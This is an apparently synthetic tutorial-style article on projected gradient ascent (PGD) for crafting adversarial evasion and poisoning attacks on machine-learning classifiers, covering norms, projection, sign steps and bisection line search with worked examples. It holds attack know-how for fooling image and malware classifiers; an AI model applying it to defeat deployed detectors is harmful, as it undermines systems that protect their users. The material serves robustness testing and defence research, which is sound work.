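# Projected gradient ascent for adversarial examples: step size, projection and stopping

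## What problem does projected gradient ascent solve?

Projected gradient ascent is a method for finding the most harmful change an attacker can make to an input within set limits. Its usual target is a classifier, a machine-learning model that sorts inputs into categories, such as spam and legitimate mail or the different handwritten digits. The method starts with an ordinary input and moves it step by step in the direction that most increases some measure of harm. If a step goes outside the limits, the method replaces the result with the nearest permitted point. Most papers call this method projected gradient descent, or PGD, and use it to test how well a model withstands attacks.

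An attacker can interfere with a model before or after training. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters an input at test time so that a trained model misclassifies it; the altered input is called an adversarial example. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the training data so that the resulting model performs worse. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, organises its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning around the same division. Both kinds of attack are instances of one optimisation problem.

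### Classifiers, losses and gradients

An image from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, has 28 × 28 pixels, so a classifier receives it as a vector x of 784 numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. With two classes, labelled −1 and +1, the model computes a score f(x) from x and its parameters w. It predicts +1 if the score is positive and −1 if it is negative. The points where the score is zero form the decision boundary, and a score far from zero means a confident prediction.

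A loss ℓ(y, x, w) is a number that grows as the model's answer on x gets worse, given the true label y. *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) uses one of the simplest possible losses for evasion, −y·f(x), where f(x) is the model's score. If the true label is +1 and the score is 1.5, the loss is −1.5; if an attacker lowers the score to −1.5, the loss rises to 1.5. Training keeps the data fixed and adjusts the model's parameters w until the average loss is small. Lecture notes from MIT describe the attack as the reverse of training, because it keeps w fixed and searches for a change to the input that makes the loss large.

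The gradient of the loss, ∇ₓℓ, makes that search practical. It has one entry per feature, which is the rate at which the loss changes as that feature alone increases. A small change δ in the input raises the loss by approximately δ·∇ₓℓ, the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its gradient entry. One pass of backpropagation, which is also used to train neural networks, computes the whole gradient.

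### Measuring the size of a change

An attacker who could change anything would swap the input for a different one, so the problem must limit the size of the change, which is usually measured with one of three norms. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute changes to all features. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squared changes. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature. Demontis and colleagues describe how these limits affect images. ℓ2 and ℓ∞ limits usually lead to slight changes in all pixels, which look like a faint blur, while an ℓ1 limit leads to large changes in a few pixels, which look like grains of salt and pepper.

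A small linear example shows how the norm shapes the attack. Take two features without upper or lower limits, the score f(x) = 2x₁ − x₂, and the point (1, 0.5) with true label +1. The score is 1.5, and the gradient of the loss −f is (−2, 1) everywhere. If the attacker may move the point by at most ε, the best moves are these:

| Norm | Best move | Fall in the score | ε that reaches the boundary |
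|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | −ε on the first feature only | 2ε | 0.75 |
| ℓ2 | length ε along (−2, 1) | about 2.24ε | about 0.67 |
| ℓ∞ | −ε on the first feature, +ε on the second | 3ε | 0.5 |

The ℓ∞ row matters most for images. Under this norm, the attacker gains ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, so negligible effects from hundreds of pixels add up. A value of ε also means little without its norm. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.1 on an MNIST digit permits a change with an ℓ2 length of 2.8 and an ℓ1 length of 78.4.

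### The general problem

Demontis and colleagues write the attacker's task in one line:

x⋆ ∈ arg max A(x′, y, κ), over all x′ ∈ Φ(x)

Here x is the original point and x′ is a candidate replacement. The objective A is the number the attacker wants to maximize. The feasible set Φ(x) contains every version of x that the attacker may produce, and κ is what the attacker knows about the system. "Arg max" denotes the points at which A reaches its maximum.

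For evasion, A is the trained model's loss ℓ(y, x′, w) on the altered input x′. Two conditions define Φ(x). The distance ‖x′ − x‖ₚ, in the attacker's chosen norm p, must not exceed the perturbation bound ε, and every feature must stay between a lower and an upper limit. The second condition, called the box constraint, keeps pixel values valid. The attacker can also use it to freeze part of an image by setting both limits for each pixel in that part to the pixel's original value.

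With more than two classes, the model produces one score per class. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a survey of the field, defines the objective as the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the true class. This difference is positive exactly when the model errs. An attacker who wants one particular wrong answer instead maximises the score of that class minus the highest score among the others.

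Poisoning needs more machinery because the altered point influences the model only through training. The attacker adds a point x′ with a fixed label y to the training set D_tr, and the learner then finds its parameters by minimising its training objective 𝓛. The attacker judges the result on a separate, clean validation set D_val:

maximise L(D_val, w⋆) over x′, where w⋆ minimises 𝓛(D_tr ∪ {(x′, y)}, w) over w

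This is a bilevel problem, one optimisation inside another. The formula for A no longer contains x′, but A still depends on it, since a different x′ produces a different w⋆. The gradient of A with respect to x′, called the hypergradient, has to capture that dependence and takes far more computation than an evasion gradient. Once the attacker has computed it, the problem has the same form as before, which is to increase a number while keeping the point inside a set. Demontis and colleagues apply this to poisoning that raises the error rate in general (an availability attack), not to poisoning that targets a few chosen test points. They state the problem for a single attack point, and an attacker with several can optimise them one at a time.

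### Maximum confidence or minimum distance

The formulation above limits how much the attacker may change the input, and the goal is to find the worst result within that limit. Much of the early work on neural networks instead fixed the result and minimized the change. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) looked for the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that makes a network assign an image to a chosen class. According to Biggio and Roli, the aim was to understand what networks had learned, and the necessary changes were expected to be conspicuous, but they turned out to be almost invisible.

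In the two-feature example with an ℓ∞ limit, a minimum-distance attack stops as soon as it passes (0.5, 1), where the score is zero. A maximum-confidence attack with ε = 1 continues to (0, 1.5), where the score is −1.5 and the model's confidence in the wrong answer equals its original confidence in the right one. A maximum-confidence attack always uses the full perturbation limit when the model is linear, but the best point may lie inside the limit when the model is nonlinear, though attacks generally end at or near the edge.

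Projected gradient ascent suits the maximum-confidence problem because the objective changes smoothly with x′, so it has a gradient, and the constraints are simple shapes, so finding the nearest permitted point takes little computation. In the minimum-distance problem, the objective is a simple distance, but the constraint is that the label must change, and a label changes in jumps that give no gradient to follow. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, a benchmark of more than 100 attack implementations, give this as the reason gradient descent cannot solve the minimum-distance problem directly. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* instead added the loss to a weighted distance and searched for a suitable weight. Cinà and colleagues, who call attacks on the two problems fixed-budget and minimum-norm attacks, turn a fixed-budget attack into a minimum-norm one by running it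 repeatedly. They double ε if the attack fails or halve it if it succeeds, then narrow the search to the smallest ε that works.

Security researchers prefer points that the model misclassifies with high confidence. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) note in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* that a point that has only just crossed the boundary is a weak attack, because the defender can undo it by shifting the decision threshold slightly. High-confidence points are also more likely to fool a second model with a different boundary.

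If an attack finds the smallest successful change for every test input, the error rate at any ε is the fraction of inputs whose change is below ε. Cinà and colleagues draw their curves this way. Biggio and Roli therefore claim too much when they also argue that minimum-distance attacks support guarantees only against an average level of perturbation, whereas fixed-budget attacks give the error rate at each ε. However, minimum distances don't measure how badly wrong the model can become within the limit.

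### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, κ contains the training data, the features, the learning algorithm and the trained parameters, so the attacker can compute the gradient of the real target. Demontis and colleagues describe white-box results as empirical upper bounds on the damage to a system. That description is fair when the comparison is with attackers who know less and search in the same way. But a different search could do more damage, because the objective usually has many separate peaks and a gradient method may stop on a low one.

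An attacker without such access can train a surrogate, which is a stand-in model fitted to similar data. The attacker then runs the ascent on the surrogate and hopes that the result transfers to the target. The formulas stay the same, but use the surrogate's parameters instead of the target's. Demontis and colleagues tested this on MNIST images of eights and nines. They trained each target on 5,900 images and each surrogate on 5,900 different ones, and never queried the target. Biggio and colleagues also considered an attacker who can query the target for labels for the surrogate's training data. A surrogate helps even an attacker with full access if the target, such as a decision tree, has no usable gradient.

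An attack keeps more of its effect when transferred to another model if the two models' gradients are more alike. For an ℓ2 limit and a nearly linear loss, Demontis and colleagues show that the rise in the target's loss equals the rise from a white-box attack multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the gradients, so an angle of 60 degrees halves the rise.

The terms "black-box" and "gray-box" have no settled definitions. Demontis and colleagues call their surrogate setting black-box, although their attacker knows which features the model uses. Biggio and Roli call the same setting gray-box, and NIST lists knowledge of the features among typical gray-box assumptions.

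### From poisoning to PGD

Gradient ascent was first used in this line of work for poisoning. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) attacked classifiers that separate two classes with as wide a margin as possible. They moved one training point in small steps of fixed size, following the gradient to increase the validation loss. On pairs of MNIST digits, adding that single point to 100 training images raised the error rate from between 2 and 5 percent to between 15 and 20 percent in the runs they show. They also had to limit how far the point could move, because the loss can grow without limit for a linear model.

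The evasion attack of Biggio and colleagues, first published in 2013, introduced projection. It lowered a malicious file's score by gradient descent, returning the file's features to the edge of the permitted region whenever a step left it, and it evaded detectors of malicious PDF files. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) then cut the search to one step with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same amount in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry. Even with this single step, one network misclassified 89.4 percent of the resulting images.

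In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), Mądry, Makelov and colleagues repeated that step many times from random starting points, projecting after each step. This is what most people now mean by PGD. The paper credited the multi-step version to earlier work, and Biggio and Roli regard it as a rediscovery of the 2013 method. Mądry and colleagues focused on defence, training networks on the adversarial examples that PGD found, so the attack became the inner maximisation in a training problem.

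In a 2019 USENIX Security paper, Demontis and colleagues used a single algorithm for both evasion and poisoning. They also replaced the fixed step with a line search, which tries several step sizes along the gradient and keeps the best. The 2012 poisoning paper had rejected a line search because retraining the model after large trial steps could take too much computation.

### Ascent and descent

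Some of these works minimise a function and others maximise its negative, so they differ only in sign. The function −A is lowest exactly where A is highest, and its gradient is −∇A. A descent step on −A with step size η therefore goes from x to x − η∇(−A) = x + η∇A, which is the ascent step on A. Projection depends only on the feasible set, so both versions produce the same points. For a malicious file with label y = +1, lowering the score f(x) is the same as raising the loss −y·f(x).

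Maximising a loss is the same as minimising its negative, so Mądry and colleagues describe an attack that raises the loss as projected gradient descent "on the negative loss function". Cinà and colleagues define a loss that is large when the model is right, and their attacker minimises it. NIST also describes PGD as minimising the loss, which is correct for a loss like that or for one that measures the distance to a class the attacker chooses. Minimising the ordinary training loss on the true label would make the input easier to classify correctly.

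The sign of the objective matters wherever an algorithm compares successive values. The 2013 evasion algorithm minimises its objective F but stops once F(new) − F(old) falls below a small positive constant. As written, that rule ends the search after the first successful step, because any decrease in F makes the difference negative. This is presumably a mistake, perhaps carried over from the 2012 ascent algorithm, where the same test is correct. Demontis and colleagues compare the absolute difference, which works for both ascent and descent.

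## What happens in one iteration?

Demontis and colleagues solve the attacker's problem with a six-line loop, which they use for both evasion and poisoning. Its only input beyond the quantities in the general problem is a small tolerance τ.

1. Set the attack point x′ to x.
2. Repeat lines 3 to 5.
3. Store the current attack point: x ← x′.
4. Update it: x′ ← Π(x + η∇A(x, y, κ)), choosing the step size η by line search.
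5. Leave the loop once |A(x′, y, κ) − A(x, y, κ)| ≤ τ.
6. Return x′.

Line 1 starts the attack at the unaltered input. For nonlinear classifiers, Demontis and colleagues also run the loop from a second starting point, a random point of the opposite class projected onto the feasible set. Starting there may lead the attack to a higher local maximum.

Line 4 computes the gradient at the stored point, moves the point by η times that gradient, and replaces the result with the nearest point in Φ. A poisoning attacker has to retrain the model on the current attack point before computing the gradient. The bisection line search compares values of A after projection, so it looks for the best point on the projection arc, the path that the projected point follows as η grows from zero. A search that compared values before projection could choose a step whose gain disappears when the point is projected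 back onto Φ.

Lines 3 to 5 make up one outer iteration. The current point is stored so that line 5 can compare it with the new one. In the preprint by Demontis and colleagues, the algorithm returns x, the point stored before the last update, while the conference version returns x′. This slip hardly matters if line 5 ended the loop, because the values of A at the two points then differ by at most τ. It could matter if the loop reached a cap on the number of iterations while A was still rising.

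### Three iterations by hand

Take the objective A(x₁, x₂) = −(x₁ − 3)² − 2(x₂ − 1)², which peaks at (3, 1), where A is 0. The original point is (0, 0), where A is −11. The attacker may move it an ℓ2 distance of at most 1, so Φ is the disc of radius 1 around (0, 0), and the peak lies outside it.

The gradient is (−2(x₁ − 3), −4(x₂ − 1)), which equals (6, 4) at the start and has length √52, or about 7.21. A step of size η leads to (6η, 4η), which is outside the disc once η exceeds 1/7.21, or about 0.139. Projection then shortens the step to length 1, so every larger η gives the same point, (0.832, 0.555), where A is about −5.10. Along the projection arc, A increases until η reaches 0.139 and then stays constant.

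At the new point the gradient is (4.34, 1.78). Any positive step now leaves the disc, and projection returns it to a slightly different place on the edge, so a growing η slides the point along the circle. This time the choice of η matters:

| η in the second iteration | Projected point | A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.832, 0.555) | −5.097 |
| 0.05 | (0.852, 0.523) | −5.068 |
| 0.139 | (0.873, 0.488) | −5.049 |
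| 0.283 | (0.889, 0.457) | −5.044 |
| 1 | (0.911, 0.412) | −5.055 |
| very large | (0.925, 0.380) | −5.074 |

The iteration raises A the most when η ≈ 0.283. Larger steps overshoot along the circle, but even a very large one leaves A higher than before the iteration.

A third iteration changes almost nothing. The gradient at (0.889, 0.457) is (4.22, 2.17), which is 4.75 times the point's coordinates, so it points straight out of the disc and projection undoes any step the attacker takes. If the line search had stopped at η = 0.28 in the second iteration, the third would add about a millionth to A, and line 5 would end the loop for any ordinary tolerance.

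The gradient is still large when the loop ends. It would be zero at a peak inside the disc, but a point on the edge is stationary if no allowed move increases A to first order, and (0.889, 0.457) meets that condition. It is also the best point in the disc, because A has a single dome-shaped peak and the disc is convex. With a neural network's loss, a stationary point may not be the best point in the allowed region.

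### Keeping the limit on the original input

Line 3 overwrites x, which also denotes the original input. Because the feasible set is Φ(x), a literal implementation could recompute it around each updated x. The limit would then apply to each iteration separately, and the perturbation could grow by up to ε each time.

If the disc in the example moved with the attack point, the second iteration could reach (1.76, 0.93) and the third (2.75, 1.04). The attack point would then be 2.94 from the original input, nearly three times the permitted distance, and A would be about −0.06. A tester could not use a success at that point to judge robustness at ε = 1.

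The set therefore has to stay centred on the original input, which needs its own name, such as x₀. Biggio's *Source code for secml.optim.optimizers.c_optimizer_pgd_ls*, an implementation for the SecML software library, stores the centre in the distance constraint, so moving the attack point doesn't affect it.

### The steepest direction under each norm

For a small move v from the current point, A rises by approximately g·v, where g is the gradient. The steepest direction is the v of length 1 that maximizes g·v, so it depends on how the attacker measures length.

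Under the ℓ2 norm, g·v equals the length of g times the length of v times the cosine of the angle between them. The cosine is largest when the two point the same way, so the best direction is the normalised gradient:

v = g / ‖g‖₂, with a rise of ‖g‖₂ per unit of length

For g = (6, 4), the step is (0.832, 0.555) and the predicted rise in A is 7.21. The first iteration above took this step and raised A by 5.90. The difference of 1.31 comes from the curvature of A, which the first-order estimate leaves out.

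The ℓ∞ norm limits each feature separately, so the attacker can solve the problem one feature at a time. The contribution gᵢvᵢ, with vᵢ between −1 and 1, is largest when vᵢ has full size and the same sign as gᵢ:

v = sign(g), with a rise of ‖g‖₁ per unit of length

For g = (6, 4), the direction is (1, 1) and the rise is 10. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step of length ε in this direction. *Old Optimizer, New Norm* (2024) derives the same rule for training algorithms that use only the signs of gradients. If an entry of g is exactly zero, any value between −1 and 1 for that feature gives the same rise. *Multiple Perturbation Attack* (2022) uses zero, which leaves the feature unchanged.

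The ℓ1 norm gives the attacker a single budget to divide among all the features. A unit of budget spent on feature i raises A by |gᵢ|, so all of it should go to the feature with the largest entry:

v = sign(gᵢ) for the largest |gᵢ| and 0 elsewhere, with a rise of maxᵢ |gᵢ| per unit of length

For the gradient (6, 4), the direction is (1, 0) and the rise is 6. At (1, 0), the gradient of A is (4, 4), so the two features tie and the attacker can put the whole unit on either one or split it between them. *Norm-Constrained Flows and Sign-Based Optimization* (2025) shows that any such split is optimal. Demontis and colleagues instead describe setting every tied entry to ±1, which would use two units of budget here. Biggio's code picks one of the tied features.

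In all three cases, the largest possible rise is a norm of the gradient, called the dual of the norm that limits the move. The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and the ℓ1 and ℓ∞ norms are duals of each other.

*Mind the box* (2021) notes that the ℓ1 rule works badly when the attacker can run only a few iterations, since each iteration changes only one of an image's thousands of pixels. An earlier attack, SLIDE, spreads the step over a chosen number of the largest gradient entries for efficiency. *Mind the box* partly justifies this by including the limits on pixel values when calculating the steepest direction. A pixel scaled between 0 and 1 can change by at most 1, so using an ℓ1 budget of 10 in full means changing at least ten pixels. The steepest direction then changes the pixels with the largest gradient entries one after another, each as far as its limit allows, until the budget is used up.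 The number of pixels changed therefore depends on how much room each has left.

Line 4 of the algorithm moves along the raw gradient whatever the norm. It doesn't need these special directions because a long enough step followed by projection produces the right direction anyway. Expanding the squared distance shows that the nearest point of Φ to x + ηg is the point z of Φ that maximises g·z − ‖z − x‖²/(2η). As η grows, the second term shrinks towards zero, leaving only g·z to maximise. If x is the centre of a ball, the projected step is then the best move for that ball's norm. With g = (6, 4) and radius 1, the projected step reaches (0.832, 0.555) in the ℓ2 ball once η is at least 0.139, (1, 1) in the ℓ∞ ball once η is at least 0.25, and (1, 0) in the ℓ1 ball once η is at least 0.5.

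An attack can end at a worse point if its step direction doesn't suit the ball it projects onto. Suppose the attacker in the example uses the sign of the gradient but keeps the ℓ2 disc. Both entries of the gradient are positive throughout, so every step goes along the diagonal and the attack ends at (0.707, 0.707), where A is −5.43. A line search can't help, because further steps along the diagonal project back to the same point. Line 5 then ends the loop with a lower value of A than a single ordinary gradient step achieved.

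### What the step size measures

With the raw gradient, the move before projection has length η‖g‖₂, so η = 0.139 moves the point a distance of 1 in the first iteration and 0.65 in the second. The distance also depends on the scale of the objective. Multiplying A by ten would leave the best points unchanged, but the first step would reach the edge at η = 0.0139 instead of 0.139.

Before each line search, Biggio's code divides the gradient by its length, which makes η a distance in input space. This changes the value of η at each point on the projection arc but not the arc itself, so an exact search would find the same best point. In practice, a search starts with a smallest step and covers a limited range, and both are easier to choose as distances. The code also sets to zero the gradient entries of features that are already at a limit and would cross it, so that none of the step goes to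 them.

Normalisation matters far more when the step size is fixed. Raw steps shrink as the gradient shrinks near a peak, while normalised steps keep their length. Under the sign rule with step size α, every pixel with a nonzero gradient entry moves by exactly α, however little it affects the loss. The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM) sets α to ε/T for a run of T iterations, so no pixel can move by more than ε in total. The user has to fix T in advance, because a run that stops halfway has used at most half the permitted change. PGD takes larger steps and starts from a random point, so it needs the projection.

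Raw gradients of image classifiers are tiny, which makes a fixed multiplier awkward. In *Rethinking PGD Attack*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tuned sign steps and raw-gradient steps for ℓ∞ attacks. They searched sign steps between 0.2ε and 2ε, and raw-gradient multipliers from 1 to beyond 30,000. On a network trained to resist attacks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs, seven sign steps with ε = 8/255 left 43.19 percent of the test images correctly classified. Seven raw steps were slightly weaker, leaving 44.54 percent. Sign steps pushed 86.9 percent of pixel values to the edge of their permitted range, compared with 59.1 percent for raw steps.

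Yang and colleagues conclude that using the sign of the gradient works because it moves more pixels further. Their theorem supports this only loosely, because it shows that a larger change raises the upper limit on the gain from a step, which does not guarantee a larger gain. Their own variant counts against a simple version of the explanation. It adds up raw steps without clipping the running total, and clips only the final output and the copy used to compute the gradient. The variant left 42.88 percent of images correctly classified with only 70.6 percent of pixel values at the edge. Clipping the running total after every step erases how strongly earlier gradients pushed each pixel, and keeping that record seems to help.

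The raw gradient was also more effective early on. After one step, the network still classified 58.74 percent of images correctly under the raw attack, against 65.51 percent under the sign attack, which caught up at the third step. The comparison is imperfect because the sign attack started from random points and the raw attack from the original images; each used the start that made it stronger. On several other networks, including one trained on ImageNet photographs, seven raw steps beat seven sign steps by up to about half a percentage point. The sign is therefore a good default for a short ℓ∞ attack with a fixed step, but it isn't required.

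### Can taking the sign prevent convergence?

The sign keeps the direction of each gradient entry and discards its size, so a fixed sign step does not shorten as the attack approaches a peak. If we change the limit on the worked objective to an ℓ∞ limit of 1.5, the best allowed point is (1.5, 1), which is on the edge for the first feature but inside the range for the second. With α = 0.4, the first feature rises to 1.5 and stays there. The second moves through 0.4, 0.8 and 1.2, then returns to 0.8 and keeps alternating between 0.8 and 1.2. A therefore stays at −2.33, below its best allowed value of −2.25.

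*On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2021) gives an even simpler example, minimising x₁² + x₂². From (α/2, α/2), a sign step of size α leads to (−α/2, −α/2), and the next step leads back. Ordinary gradient descent with a small fixed multiplier converges for this function. Li and colleagues restore convergence by multiplying the sign by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so the steps shrink with the gradient. They prove that the remaining error then falls by at least a constant factor per step on smooth bowl-shaped functions, provided the multiplier is small enough.

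*The Power of Decaying Steps* (Tao, Dai et al., 2026) describes the same failure in terms of step sizes. Since sign(gᵢ) equals gᵢ/|gᵢ|, a sign step of size α is an ordinary gradient step in which feature i has its own multiplier, α/|gᵢ|. That multiplier grows without limit as gᵢ approaches zero, whereas standard convergence proofs for general functions rely on multipliers that decay. In the example above, the second feature's gradient entry is 0.8 at x₂ = 0.8, so its multiplier is 0.4/0.8 = 0.5. For a curve with this curvature, 0.5 is the multiplier at which ordinary gradient ascent jumps to the mirror-image point on the other side of the peak.

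Smaller steps stop this kind of oscillation, and so does a line search, but neither prevents every failure, because taking the sign can also change the direction of the step. Karimireddy, Rebjock and colleagues (2019), in *Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes*, show this with a function, one version of which is f(x₁, x₂) = 0.5|x₁ + x₂| + |x₁ − x₂|. Its minimum is 0, at the origin. Wherever x₁ + x₂ is positive and x₁ differs from x₂, the sign of the gradient is (1, −1) or (−1, 1), so each step leaves x₁ + x₂ unchanged. If the sum starts at 2, f never falls below 1, whatever step sizes the user chooses.

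This example depends on sharp creases in f. On a smooth function without constraints, the first-order gain from a small sign step is the step size times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient, so a good line search can make progress until the gradient vanishes. Many neural networks have creases because their units switch on and off abruptly, but that alone doesn't show that attacks on them get stuck in this way.

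In an ℓ∞ attack, unlike in these examples, most pixels end at a limit. A pixel at its upper limit stays there as long as its gradient entry is positive, even with sign steps of fixed size. In the seven-step attack by Yang and colleagues, only about 13 percent of pixel values were still between their limits and free to oscillate.

Tao, Dai and colleagues attribute a drop in I-FGSM's success rate to overshooting and oscillation. They used the attack to generate adversarial images on one ImageNet classifier, ResNet-50, and tested them on another, Inception-v3. The attack fooled Inception-v3 on 37.1 percent of images after two iterations but on only 15.5 percent after twenty. However, the success rate on Inception-v3 does not measure convergence on ResNet-50. Further iterations could raise the loss on ResNet-50 by exploiting that model's peculiarities, and the images would then transfer less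 well even if the ascent were working perfectly.

Replacing the sign seems to have little effect on how often the attack fools the attacked model. In *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) replaced it with a scaling based on all past gradients, so that one small gradient entry no longer causes a disproportionate step. With ten iterations and ε = 8/255, I-FGSM fooled the attacked ResNet-34 network on 99.6 percent of images, and the replacement fooled it on 99.8 percent. On Inception-v3 the rates were 20.6 and 21.4 percent. Attacks on an undefended network have almost no room to improve at this ε, so the comparison doesn't show how much the sign weakens the attack against a robust one.

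The convergence proofs in both papers assume that the loss is concave, or dome-shaped, throughout the permitted region. The papers justify this by noting that the region is small and that a successful attack raises the loss. Neither fact implies concavity, since a loss that curves upwards can also rise within a small region.

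## How does bisection choose the step size?

Line 4 of the algorithm leaves the step size to a line search along the projection arc. With g = ∇A for the gradient at the current point x, the search maximises a function of η alone:

φ(η) = A(Π(x + ηg)), for η ≥ 0

Bisection searches over only one variable, the step size, even if the input is an image with thousands of pixels. The gradient g stays fixed during the search, so most of the computation is running the model on trial points. Demontis and colleagues use bisection with at most 20 iterations per search, and accept the extra computation because well-chosen steps reduce the number of outer iterations.

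### Bracketing and halving

Bisection needs an interval to halve, so the search first brackets a peak of φ, which means finding two step sizes with a peak between them. It tries a small step and keeps doubling it until φ is falling at the trial point. Since φ was still rising at the previous trial, a peak lies between the last two step sizes.

The search then checks only the sign of φ's slope at the midpoint of the interval. If φ is rising there, the peak lies further along, so the midpoint becomes the new lower end. If φ is falling, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. Each trial halves the interval, so ten trials shrink it by a factor of 1,024.

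The earlier objective, A(x₁, x₂) = −(x₁ − 3)² − 2(x₂ − 1)², can serve as an example if the attacker may now move up to 5 from (0, 0) instead of 1. The peak at (3, 1) is then inside the disc. Scaling the gradient (6, 4) to length 1 gives the direction (0.832, 0.555), so η is the distance moved. Projection changes nothing until η reaches 5, and up to there

φ(η) = −11 + 7.211η − 1.308η²

This curve peaks at η = 2.757, where A is −1.059. Suppose the search may only use multiples of 0.1 and starts at 0.1:

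| Step η | A | φ at this step | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 1.6 | from −10.29 up to −2.81 | rising | none yet |
| 3.2 | −1.315 | falling | 1.6 to 3.2 |
| 2.4 | −1.226 | rising | 2.4 to 3.2 |
| 2.8 | −1.061 | falling | 2.4 to 2.8 |
| 2.6 | −1.091 | rising | 2.6 to 2.8 |
| 2.7 | −1.063 | rising | 2.7 to 2.8 |

The two ends are now neighbours on the grid, and the search keeps the better one, 2.8. The doubling stopped at 3.2 because of the slope. A rule that compared only the values of A would have continued to 6.4, since A is higher at 3.2 than at 1.6.

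At the new point, (2.330, 1.553), A is −1.061. This is only 0.002 below the best value on the line, so a finer grid would gain almost nothing. A reaches 0 at (3, 1), which is not on the line, so a larger gain requires a new search direction. At an exact maximum along a line, the slope along that line is zero, so the next gradient is perpendicular to it. Here the next gradient is nearly perpendicular, and a second search on the same grid chooses η = 0.7 and raises A to −0.099.

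### When the path has several peaks

Bisection converges to a peak of φ inside its bracket. If φ has only one peak, that peak is its maximum. *Line Search for Convex Minimization* (Orseau and Hutter, 2023) presents bisection as a method for functions with a single valley, which is the equivalent condition for minimization. A neural network's loss is not guaranteed to have a single peak.

Even a dome-shaped objective, which has only one peak along any straight line, can have two along the projection arc. An example is A = −5(x₁ − 1)² − 0.5(x₂ − 2)², starting from (0, 0) with the single constraint x₁ ≤ 1.5. The gradient there is (10, 2). An unscaled gradient step of size η leads to (10η, 2η) until x₁ reaches its limit at η = 0.15, and to (1.5, 2η) after that.

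The first feature passes its ideal value of 1 at η = 0.1, and the overshoot soon lowers φ more than the second feature raises it. So φ peaks near η = 0.104, where A is −1.61, and falls to −2.70 at η = 0.15. Beyond that point, the limit stops the first feature from getting worse while the second keeps improving, so φ rises to a higher peak of −1.25 at η = 1.

The first step determines which peak the search finds. Starting at 0.03, the search doubles the step to 0.06 and then 0.12, where φ is falling, so it stops doubling and settles near 0.104. Starting at 0.01, it eventually doubles from 0.08 to 0.16 and skips the whole interval where φ falls. Because φ is rising again at 0.16, the search keeps doubling and ends at 1. Further halvings wouldn't lead the first search to the higher peak, because that peak is outside its bracket.

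### Golden-section search

Golden-section search also narrows a bracket, but without using slopes. It compares φ at two points inside the interval and discards the part beyond the point where φ is lower. If φ has a single peak, that part can't contain it. The points are spaced by the golden ratio, so each round after the first reuses a point from the previous round and needs only one new evaluation of φ. Each round shrinks the interval by a factor of about 1.62.

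Bisection halves the interval at each step but also needs the slope. A line search can estimate the slope by evaluating φ a second time, a tiny distance further along. Each halving then takes two evaluations, so the interval shrinks by a factor of about 1.41 per evaluation. Golden-section search therefore needs fewer evaluations when slopes come from extra evaluations. Cutting an interval to a sixteenth, as in the worked example, takes eight evaluations by bisection and seven by golden section. The gap widens with precision, and cutting the interval by a factor of 2,048 takes 22 evaluations by bisection and 17 by golden section.

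Orseau and Hutter found the same ordering when they counted a gradient as a separate query. To minimise x² between −20 and 7 to within 10⁻¹⁰, bisection took 42 queries and golden-section search took 33. Their two methods took 28 and 27, because they used tangents or secants to rule out more of the interval. Those shortcuts assume a convex function, or a dome-shaped one when maximising. A neural network's loss may not have that shape, so the shortcuts could discard the wrong part of the interval.

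### Backtracking and the Armijo condition

An attacker can also settle for a step that is good enough. Backtracking starts with a fairly long step and shortens it, usually by half, until the objective has risen sufficiently. For a direction d, the usual test is the Armijo condition:

A(x + ηd) ≥ A(x) + c·η(g·d), with c between 0 and 1

The product η(g·d) is the rise that the gradient predicts for the step, so the condition requires the actual rise to be at least a fraction c of it. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives 0.0001 as a common value of c, which makes the test very lenient.

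Backtracking always ends if the objective is smooth and d points uphill. For any fixed fraction below 1, a short enough step achieves more than that fraction of the predicted rise, because the error of the linear prediction becomes small compared with the predicted rise. Zhang and Shum (2026), in *Formalization of Line Search Methods by Lean*, proved this with Lean, a computer proof checker. They credit the method to Larry Armijo's 1966 work, which offered an alternative to the exact searches of earlier decades. *Projected Gradient Methods with Momentum* (2026) bounds the number of trials using a related fact, that the accepted step is at most one reduction below a fixed threshold.

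In the radius-5 example, backtracking with c = 0.0001 accepts any step up to about 5, and the first trial decides the outcome:

| First trial | c | Accepted step | A afterwards | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001 | 1 | −5.10 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 4 | −3.08 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 2 | −1.81 | 2 |

All three take much less computation than bisection but leave A lower than the −1.061 that bisection reached. Backtracking never tries a step longer than its first one, so if the first step is short, it can miss most of the available gain. Orseau and Hutter consider backtracking quite sensitive to its parameters and see no choice of them that works well everywhere.

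A better first trial reduces the problem. *A Hybrid Quasi-Newton Projected-Gradient Method* (van den Berg, 2016) describes a method that estimates the first trial from how much the gradient changed over the previous move. For the second iteration of the worked example, the estimated distance is 0.99 and the best is 0.75. The method also compares the new value with the worst of several recent values instead of the latest one, so it can accept a step that temporarily makes the value worse.

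### Straight line or projection arc

Demontis and colleagues specify a search along the projection arc. This arc is a straight line while the trial points stay inside Φ and departs from that line only at the edge of Φ.

Backtracking works on the arc too, with one change to the test. *Selection of Input Primitives for the Generalized Label Correcting Method* (2016) attributes this version to Dimitri Bertsekas and notes that it follows the projection of the ray onto the feasible set, not the ray itself. The predicted rise then has to use the move that remains after projection:

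A(x(η)) ≥ A(x) + c·g·(x(η) − x), where x(η) = Π(x + ηg)

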